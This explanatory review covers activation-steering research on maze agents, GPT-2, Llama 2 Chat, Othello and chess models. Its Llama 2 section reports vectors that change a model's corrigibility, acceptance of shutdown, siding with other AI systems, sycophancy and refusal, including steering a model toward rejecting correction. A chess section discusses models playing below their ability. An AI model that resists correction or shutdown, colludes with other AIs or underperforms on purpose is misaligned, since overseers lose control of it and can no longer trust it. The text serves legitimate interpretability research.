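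The distinction matters in practice. Convincing a delivery robot that a parcel is in the kitchen can make it go there, but doesn't change what it does with parcels. The reader expected changing beliefs to be an unreliable way to control a capable agent with complicated plans, and the team agreed.

The team's method would tend to find beliefs because subtracting one activation from another reveals only what differs between two inputs. Cheese brought reward in every training maze, so the network never needed to compute from the picture whether cheese was worth having. The value of cheese could be fixed in the network's weights, where no contrast pair would reveal it. But the pull of the cheese varies with its position, so the activations may also contain some of w.

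### Looking for the goal elsewhere

*Searching for Goals* offers some support for looking for goals in a model's weights. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes predicted its likely next goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observations, because the next goal is usually obvious from the situation. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

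Changing the agent's weights did alter its behavior. The study trained copies of the agent further on different rewards, such as one given only for killing cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the weights that changed most into the original agent made it perform as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Because the transplanted weights came from new training, the experiment doesn't show that the original agent already had a goal stored there. *Searching for Goals* interprets the result as strengthening the agent's reflexes rather than redirecting its long-term plans.

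Contrast pairs can also keep the cheese in the same place and change the correct move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* uses two mazes that differ by a single piece of wall. The mouse has to go up to get the cheese in one maze and right in the other. Any part of the maze network with the same activations in both mazes can't distinguish the two moves.

Sometimes there is no suitable pair of inputs to compare. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid with an upper and a lower route to the same goal, then tried to make it prefer one route. At the fork, the observation is the same whether the agent is about to go up or down, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. A mean-difference vector from the complete runs isn't zero, but it reflects the squares the agent passes through after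 it has chosen.

Their alternative starts from the action. For each step in a set of recorded runs, they calculate the direction in activation space that would most quickly raise the probability of the action taken, weight it by how much reward followed, and average:

v = mean[(G − B) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

Here π(a | o) is the policy's probability of taking action a after observation o, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activation h. G is the reward that followed, which is high for runs along the preferred route, and B is a typical reward. The gradients for going up and going down differ even when the activation is the same. Dathathri and colleagues had also steered with gradients, but they recomputed them for every token, while this method produces one fixed vector.

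| Method | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Mean-difference vector | 41% | 52% |
| Gradient vector | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The gradient vector did almost as well as fine-tuning for the upper route, and the agent's paths became only slightly longer. The two routes lead to the same place and look the same to the agent before and after steering, so this is closer to changing a preference than anything in the cheese experiments. But Poupart and colleagues warn that an effect on behaviour isn't enough to establish what a vector means. This vector might only make "up" more likely at the fork.

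They also tried the method on simulated football teams. One team that pressed its opponents hard and rarely passed completed an average of 6.0 passes per match, and 29.8 with a vector that rewarded passing. It attempted five times as many passes and completed about the same share of them. A random vector had no such effect. Results for other teams and aims were mixed. A team that already passed a lot completed 28.2 passes instead of 70.2 when steered with a vector from its own matches, and vectors for winning back the ball changed little. The figures vary widely from match to match.

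### An agent with several targets

The mouse had only one object to look for. In a later study, a researcher trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, to play Heist, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to unlock the way to a gem. This network used the same channels for all four objects, with a different level of activity for each, and had no separate channels for each key like the mouse network's cheese channels.

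The researcher then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer, a far cruder method, redirected the agent much more effectively than vectors made in the same way as the cheese vector. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. This is equivalent to steering with the vector (1, 1, …, 1), where the coefficient determines the target.

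The effect seems to come from how the network tracks progress through the game. Strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Raising every activation therefore imitates a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This again looks more like a false belief about how far the game has progressed than a new preference for green keys. This account doesn't explain why lowering the activations led the agent to the red key, or why a small increase (0.3) did the same in an earlier layer.

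Setting the negative activations in a region to zero made the agent avoid that region, even though nothing blocked the way. When the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the same arm. Like the cheese vector, this edit acted on a place in the maze rather than on the object there.

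## Steering text in GPT-2 and Llama 2

In spring 2023 the team behind the maze experiments tried the same kind of subtraction on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model. Researchers had already steered a smaller GPT-2 by adding vectors to its activations, but they had found each vector by gradient descent rather than subtraction.

### A vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make a model write a particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence they started with a random vector z and adjusted it, leaving the model's weights alone, to maximise

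log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence, so the sum is the log probability that the steered model assigns to the whole sentence. They then gave the model only z and a start marker, and had it pick the most probable token at each step.

Adding the vector in a middle layer made the model reproduce nearly every sentence word for word, including some of over 40 words. Adding it only at the first token still gave a BLEU score of 99.8, where 100 is an exact copy. The score was 34 when the vector was added before the first layer, and under 7 when it was added just before the output. Sentences with their words shuffled were harder to reproduce, and random tokens were harder still. So the vectors relied on what the model had learned about English, rather than just storing text.

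This gives a language model something like the latent code of an image generator, with gradient descent as the encoder. Subramani and colleagues could then use White's method for smiles, replacing the faces with 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews. With a coefficient of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." With 1.5, the model kept repeating "bitter". The method did about as well as an autoencoder built for changing sentiment, but specialised translation-style systems did much better.

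The drawback is that every sentence needs its own search. The experiment added the sentiment vector only to the codes of known sentences, so it didn't test whether adding the vector to the model's ordinary activations would change how the model continues a prompt.

### Love minus hate

Turner and colleagues did test this, using vectors that take two runs of the model to compute. Their best-known example has four steps:

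1. Run "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL separately, and record the residual stream just before layer 6, which has 1,600 numbers for each token.
2. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", token by token.
3. Multiply the result by 5.
4. Run the prompt "I hate you because", add the result to its first few tokens just before layer 6, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The details are messier than "love minus hate" suggests. GPT-2 puts a marker at the start of each text, and it splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". The team added a space after "Love" to make the two equally long, so the changes to the prompt are:

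| Token in the prompt | What the method adds |
|---|---|
| Start marker | Nothing, because the two activations are identical |
| "I" | 5 × ("Love" − "H") |
| "hate" | 5 × (space after "Love" − "ate" after "H") |
| "you" | Nothing |
| "because" | Nothing |

A token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so the activation for "H" contains nothing about hate, which enters the vector only at the next position.

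The model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered. The team chose this pair from 30 attempts because they wanted a striking example without profanity.

The method adds nothing at "because", where the model predicts its first new word, so the vector can affect that prediction only through attention in the later layers. Leaving the last token unchanged seems to help. When the team added a wedding vector at the last token of "I went up to my friend and said", the most probable next words included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which could follow "wedding" but make no sense after "said".

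Subtracting "Hate" matters too. When the team added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", the model went on insulting the reader. A likely reason is that the activation for any short prompt contains a large part that has nothing to do with its meaning. If b is this shared part, and l and k are the parts specific to "Love" and "Hate", then

5 × (b + l) = 5b + 5l

5 × (b + l) − 5 × (b + k) = 5(l − k)

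Subtracting one word's activations from the other's cancels the part they share. Using a single word would add five times that part. For topics without a natural opposite, such as weddings, the team subtracted the activations for a space.

The added vectors are large. A vector made from "Anger" and "Calm" is about as long as the activation it changes, and the team multiplied it by 10. They estimated that the scaled vector made up about 90% of the residual stream at the tokens where they added it. Surprisingly, the model still wrote grammatical sentences, probably in part because most tokens kept their original activations.

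### Weddings, random vectors and extra words

A few striking completions are weak evidence, so Turner and colleagues also measured how a vector changes the model's predictions on text that people or other models had written. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that come next. Adding a "weddings" vector before layer 16 reduced perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 of its usual value. On unrelated sentences the ratio was 0.994, so the model got better at predicting wedding text without getting worse at the rest.

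The probabilities of individual words mostly changed as expected. On average, "bride" became about five times as probable, and "wedding", "married" and "dress" also became more probable. So did "OG" and "08", for no obvious reason. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to 29,774 general knowledge questions, such as what a salad spinner removes.

Adding the vector at layer 6 had the largest effect on what the model wrote, with more than 90% of completions containing a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. But adding it anywhere before about layer 9, including layer 6, made the model noticeably worse at predicting a text about shipping.

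As a control, the team added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, these hardly changed the text. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, yet it made the text angrier, so its effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the network. At ten times this length, random vectors changed the content, but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

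Another possibility was that steering just inserts a hidden word, so that the model in effect reads "weddings I went up to my friend". To test this, the team took the starting vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added the difference before layer 20. The text became little or no angrier. This could be because the starting vectors are much shorter than activations at layer 20. But activations from before layer 2 also worked less well than those from layer 20, even after the team scaled them up to match. The layers in between must therefore contribute something useful.

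Second, they compared the wedding vector with putting "weddings" in front of each sentence. The extra word lowered perplexity on wedding text about as much as the vector did, to 0.890 times its usual value, but raised it on unrelated text to 1.132 times. The vector therefore does something different from inserting its own word. This doesn't show that steering beats prompting, since nobody trying to get text about weddings would use that prompt. An instruction to talk about weddings would be a fairer comparison.

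### Toxicity and film reviews

A 2024 version of the paper used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on two newer models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The models continued 1,000 openings that tend to produce offensive text, and a program scored the continuations for toxicity. Steering lowered the average score modestly, from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3. OPT's text also became less fluent and less relevant to the opening.

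In the second test, the models had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier measured how often they succeeded. FUDGE and PREADD, the last two methods in this table, adjust next-token probabilities instead of activations.

| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| OPT, steered | 43.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 13.8% | 41.7% |
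| Llama 3, steered | 26.8% | 66.9% |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD with OPT | 63.1% | 62.4% |

Turner and colleagues describe their result for changing text from negative to positive sentiment as the state of the art, but this depends on using Llama 3. On OPT, PREADD did better in both directions. Turner and colleagues also write that only one method beats theirs from positive to negative, and that its text is much less fluent. That method is PREADD, but in their table FUDGE also beats theirs, with nearly the same fluency as steered OPT.

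The fluency scores are hard to compare because the team took many of the figures for rival methods from earlier papers, which had sampled tokens less cautiously. Cautious sampling produces more predictable text, which this measure scores as more fluent. The comparison between each model with and without steering is more reliable, and it shows that the vector clearly changes sentiment.

### Vectors that failed

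The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and didn't find one. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English text about a mare called "appelle". Other vectors could bring in a topic or a mood, but one made from an instruction to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase also failed, producing gibberish.

Small changes in the text could also make a vector much less effective. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, although that vector was about as long. A vector that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome stopped working well when the team slightly changed the prompt. In Llama-13B, the Eiffel Tower and anger vectors failed, as did one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt.

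The effect of larger coefficients was also hard to predict. A wedding vector broke the model's grammar at a coefficient of 100, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each calculation, which limits the effect of a very large vector. But this can't explain why the wedding vector did more damage at a smaller coefficient.

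For each published example, the team generated three completions with steering and three without, then printed the most convincing pair. The examples therefore show what the method can do, but not how often it works.

### From one pair to hundreds of questions

Averaging over many contrast pairs, as White did with faces, can make such vectors less erratic. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this for seven kinds of behaviour in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The conference version lists Rimsky as first author, so the paper is cited under both names. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Meta had already trained them to be helpful and safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

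The data are questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Panickssery and colleagues ran each question through the model twice, once followed by each letter, and recorded the activation at the letter:

v = mean[h(question + letter for the behaviour) − h(question + other letter)]

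The average covers between 290 and 1,000 questions, depending on the behaviour. The two versions in each pair differ only in the answer letter. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as B, the difference between the letters themselves cancels out, and what remains should come from the meaning of the choices.

When Llama 2 continues writing after the answer letter, it usually justifies that answer, whichever one the researchers chose. Its activation at the letter therefore probably contains information the model uses to write text consistent with the answer. In the early layers, activations separated only by which letter was chosen. About a third of the way through the network, they also began to separate by the behaviour the answer showed.

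Panickssery and colleagues steered the models by adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt, including each token the model generated. Steering worked best at layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They rescaled the vectors to the same length and mostly used coefficients of 1 and −1, since larger coefficients made the writing worse.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat

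The next table gives their results for the smaller model at layer 13. The first three columns of numbers show the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, on 50 new questions of the same kind. The last three show GPT-4's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how strongly the behaviour appeared in free-form answers. "Subtract", "none" and "add" mean coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

| Behaviour | A/B: subtract | A/B: none | A/B: add | Free: subtract | Free: none | Free: add |
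|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
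| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

"Survival instinct" is the paper's name for accepting shutdown, which is confusing because a high score means the model agrees to be switched off. Hallucination means making things up, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

Some of the effects are large. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the chance of a corrigible answer from 64% to 91%, and subtracting it lowered the chance to 20%. These figures come from choosing between two letters, the same task that produced the vectors, so the free-form results matter more. In free-form answers, the vector for immediate rewards did best. Adding it raised the score from 1.65 to 4.38, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.20. With twice the usual coefficient, adding this vector made the model say it wanted a cupcake now, and subtracting it made the model say it would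 rather wait for a double portion.

In Panickssery and colleagues' table, five of the seven vectors changed free-form answers in the intended direction both when added and when subtracted, although they write that all seven did. Subtracting the vector for siding with other AI systems slightly raised the score for that behavior. The refusal vector had no effect on free-form answers, although it worked well on the two-choice questions. On those questions, sycophancy fell whether they added or subtracted its vector.

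The vectors also added to the effect of written instructions in many cases. In the larger model, an instruction to be corrigible raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. For refusal, the instruction alone gave a probability of 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it slightly. The researchers acknowledge that better instructions might have worked as well as steering.

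At least some of these vectors could be used to read the model's text as well as to steer it. In a reply that declined to help with hacking, the activations for "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal direction, while those for the words describing the hacking pointed the opposite way.

### The cost in general knowledge

To check whether steering damaged the 13-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues gave the steered model 570 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They cut each question down to two options and measured the average probability the model gave the correct one. It was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with steering, which they describe as no significant effect.

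That is generous, because guessing between two options would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which was meant to make the model more accurate, gave the lowest score, 0.57, and removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. One possible reason is that the accurate answer to many of the hallucination questions rejects a false premise, so subtracting the vector may make the model more inclined to reject statements in general. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score to 0.58.

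Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.62. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* had reported a similar link in 2023. If a model repeats myths partly because users are likely to believe them, reducing sycophancy should also make it repeat fewer of them, but the effect is small.

The sycophancy vector may represent agreement in general, because the sycophantic answer in its training questions is the one that agrees with the user. *Playing Devil's Advocate* supports this interpretation. It compares this kind of vector with vectors for doubtful or critical characters in two chat models. Both kinds reduced sycophancy, but only the character vectors preserved accuracy when the user was right. Steering against the sycophancy vector may therefore make a model more contrary without making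 it more honest.

### Could fine-tuning do the same?

The first sycophancy vectors for Llama 2 Chat started a dispute in 2023 about how steering compares with fine-tuning. In the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Turner wrote that the vector had reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. Greenblatt guessed that Meta hadn't tried to train obvious sycophancy away, and that it would disappear if someone did.

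In the same thread, Turner explained that the comment was about what Meta had done, not about what fine-tuning could do. Turner also predicted that steering would further improve a model that had already been fine-tuned.

Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, used the same two-choice questions to compute a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune one layer of Llama 2, either towards sycophancy or against it. They then used Claude 2, a chat model from Anthropic, to assess how many free-form answers to new questions were sycophantic.

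| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Steering increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did, and combining them increased it the most. Fine-tuning reduced sycophancy to 2%, steering to 1%, and the combination to 2%. A reader argued that Greenblatt had been right, since fine-tuning had nearly eliminated sycophancy and steering had added nothing measurable. Turner replied that the result didn't refute the prediction, because both methods were already so close to zero that there was no room for further improvement. The experiment leaves open whether steering reduces sycophancy further after fine-tuning, and only a test with harder questions could settle it.

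The later version in the *Contrastive Activation Addition* paper looks more favourable to steering on free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored for sycophancy from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning against sycophancy left the score at 0.58, while steering alone lowered it to 0.26 and both together gave 0.42. But all of these scores are close to zero, and they come from only 50 prompts. On the two-choice questions, fine-tuning lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.69 to 0.29, while steering lowered it only to 0.54.

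The fine-tuning was also a weak baseline. It trained the model only to pick letters, and the researchers say they didn't optimise its settings. After fine-tuning towards sycophancy, the model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of new questions, less often than it would have by guessing. The researchers describe its lack of sycophancy in free-form answers as a failure to generalise, but the model hadn't learned to pick the sycophantic letter either.

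Steering reduced sycophancy below its level after Meta's training, but these experiments don't show that it did more than fine-tuning could. In principle it could hardly do more, because adding a fixed vector amounts to changing a layer's bias, which fine-tuning can also do. It remains unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions would produce that change.

Turner argued that it might not, because the two methods get their information differently. Once fine-tuning has made the desired letter almost certain, the model learns little more from the same questions. The steering vector is computed by comparing the activations after both letters, including the one the model would almost never choose, so it can still capture a difference. A commenter suggested that fine-tuning could give more weight to answers the model had given a low probability, which might recover much of the same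 information.

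## Playing strength in chess networks

Steering is easier to measure in board games than in conversation because the rules determine whether a move is legal and who has won. In 2024, a steering vector more than doubled a chess model's win rate in unusual positions. This work built on research into Othello, a simpler game. The Othello researchers at first missed a direction because they were looking for the wrong property.

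### Black or white, mine or yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc captures any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and the captured discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, not the rules or the board, but its top choice for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

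To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same model to test whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The probes classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black and white.

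A toy example shows why the first question failed. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the disc on a certain square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours":

| | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move | 1 | −1 |
| White to move | −1 | 1 |

This number averages 0 over both players' turns for black and white discs alike, so the mean-difference vector between the colours is zero. Adding a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because the colour depends on the product of the two numbers rather than on a weighted sum. A non-linear probe can compute that product. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, since the rules are the same for both players.

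*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the same labels work even in a single-layer Othello model, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that chess models show the same pattern.

A probe could get many squares right by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a board where discs never change colour. The linear "mine or yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that board and a perfect score, so the model must also represent the captures.

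Nanda and colleagues then used the directions to edit the model's representation of the board. They changed the owner of a disc by adding a vector at every layer, and counted how many of the model's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. With Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent, the average was 0.12.

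When a linear probe fails to find a property, the property may still have a direction if researchers describe it differently. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". But the linear representation hypothesis becomes hard to refute if researchers can keep changing the labels until a linear probe works. In this case the new labels are simple and follow from the rules, and the edits confirm that the model uses the directions.

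### A chess model trained on text

The same methods had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on about 130,000 games between people. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this was too few games and turned to chess, where far more are available. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The games were plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned only to predict the next character. The larger model has 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. None of 100 sampled games still matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reciting games from memory.

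Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each square, with 13 possible answers (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). Another probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. As a control, Karvonen fitted the same probes to an untrained network with random weights. These are the best accuracies for the larger model:

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
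|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Player's rating | 90.5% | 69.3% |

An untrained network does fairly well because random weights still pass on some information about the text. The effect of training is the difference between the columns, about 21 percentage points for rating. The rating task was also an easy version, because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen had a probe predict the exact rating, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

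### Deleting a piece

To test whether the model uses its internal board, Karvonen found the piece the model was about to move, for example a pawn on c2. Subtracting the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations should erase the pawn from that board, although the text of the game still implies that it is there. Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each.

| Larger model | Legal with the piece | Legal without the piece |
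|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Steered | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unsteered model often moved the piece that was supposed to be missing, so only 40.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board. Steering raised this to 92.0%.

The vector does more than discourage the model from moving the pawn. If that were all it did, the model could still score well on the altered board, but its moves would be legal on the original board too. The steered model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the original, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only if the pawn was gone. Moving the queen to c2, for example, is impossible while the pawn is there.

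The edit that deleted the c2 pawn also made probes detect the other pawns less distinctly. Trying a range of coefficients for each move and keeping one that worked raised the success rate to about 98%, but that is an upper limit because choosing the coefficient requires checking the answer first.

### The skill vector

For playing strength, Karvonen computed a mean-difference vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, again using turns 25 to 35. Karvonen added the vector at several layers and at every character, with coefficients small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

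The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The win rates below come from 5,000 games per setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
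| Larger, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped only a little when games began from the normal starting position. The larger model gained 2.7 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in this many games, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which favours the steered model. The gain was much larger after random openings, with the win rate rising to 2.6 times its unsteered value.

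Karvonen also made a skill vector from the weights of the rating probe. After random openings, it did almost as well as the mean-difference vector, with a win rate of 42.2% for the larger model. Karvonen writes that the mean-difference vector did better in every test of skill, but the paper's figures show that on normal boards, subtracting the probe's vector lowered the larger model's win rate further, to 7.9%.

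### Was the model imitating weak players?

Karvonen attributes the large gain to the fact that the model had been imitating weak players. It had learned to predict human games rather than win them, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between two beginners. The best prediction is then a weak move, even if the model could find a better one. Adding the skill vector would make it predict the moves of stronger players instead. Researchers have since proposed similar explanations for vectors that improve reasoning in language models.

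The vector is the same in every position, so it can't specify which piece to move, and the knowledge behind the better moves must already have been in the weights. Lopsided positions can't explain the original drop in win rate to 16.7%, because random openings should favour each side equally often, which by itself would bring the win rate closer to 50%.

It is less certain that the model was imitating anyone. Karvonen's rating probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as weak, which supports the idea. But the probe could output only "weak" or "strong", and Karvonen had fitted it to ordinary games, so it may be unreliable on games with random openings. The model may also play badly because the positions are unfamiliar, and the vector might help by making the activations more like those of ordinary games. Steering with random vectors, or with a vector computed from ordinary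 games minus games with random openings, would help to test this, but Karvonen reports neither.

The vector also recovered only about half of the lost win rate. In a blog post about the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability to play better in such positions or the vector is too crude to bring it out.

### Models that take a rating as input

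Newer chess models allow a more direct test because they take the player's rating as an input. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones.

They first fitted linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. So when the model left a threatened piece to be captured, its activations usually still encoded the threat.

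They then tried to recover the better moves without changing the rating. The figures are for ratings below 1200.

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Steering with random features | 16.3% |
| Steering with features for the relevant concept | 42.7% |
| Retraining the output layer | 82.8% |

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Retraining the output layer on activations from the highest rating alone still gave 80.0% at the lowest ratings. The high and low rating settings must therefore represent much of the necessary information in the same way.

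This supports the idea that a model can play below its ability, but the evidence is less direct than it appears from the figures. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where Maia-2 was already known to find the best move at a higher rating, and used those moves as the correct answers in the retraining. They also trained a separate output layer for each concept. These layers generally did worse than the original one on positions involving other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. So they didn't find a single control for skill in general, which is what Karvonen's vector seems to be.

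Maia-3, a later model in the same series, has something like a skill vector built in. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the formula that turns a rating k into an input vector. It mixes two learned vectors, one for weak and one for strong play, and can be rearranged as

e(k) = e(weak) + (k/5000) × [e(strong) − e(weak)]

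This has the form of a steering formula, with k/5000 as the coefficient. Litman removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed a move's score at ratings from 700 to 2500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered were deeper in the network on average. The shift was largest, at 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network, for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. For these moves, the contributions of two deep heads became four to eight times as large, while that of an important early head stayed about the same.

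Karvonen suggested that the estimate of skill acts mainly in the final layers, where it influences the choice among moves the model has already worked out. In Maia-3, at least, a higher rating also brings in calculations that had little effect on the move at a lower rating. So a skill vector may do more than uncover a better move that the model has already found, even if it adds no knowledge.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

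Karvonen's vector depends on a property that people had already labelled. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, so it may also use concepts that people have no labels for. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues had probed only for concepts that people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ones and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

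AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible sequences of moves. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the sequence that the search preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a worse one. The preferred sequence must score at least as high along v at every step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. As written, a vector of zeros would also qualify, so some further condition must exclude it. The calculation uses no human labels, because AlphaZero's search supplies the better and worse sequences.

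Most vectors found this way are of little use, since they may describe a familiar idea or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

1. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. It had to start out choosing AlphaZero's move less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
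3. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested steering. Moving activations along the vectors for known strategic themes made AlphaZero's network better at puzzles on those themes. The vectors that best identified their theme in new positions helped the most. This shows the method can find directions the network uses, but the test covered human themes rather than the new concepts.

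### Teaching the grandmasters

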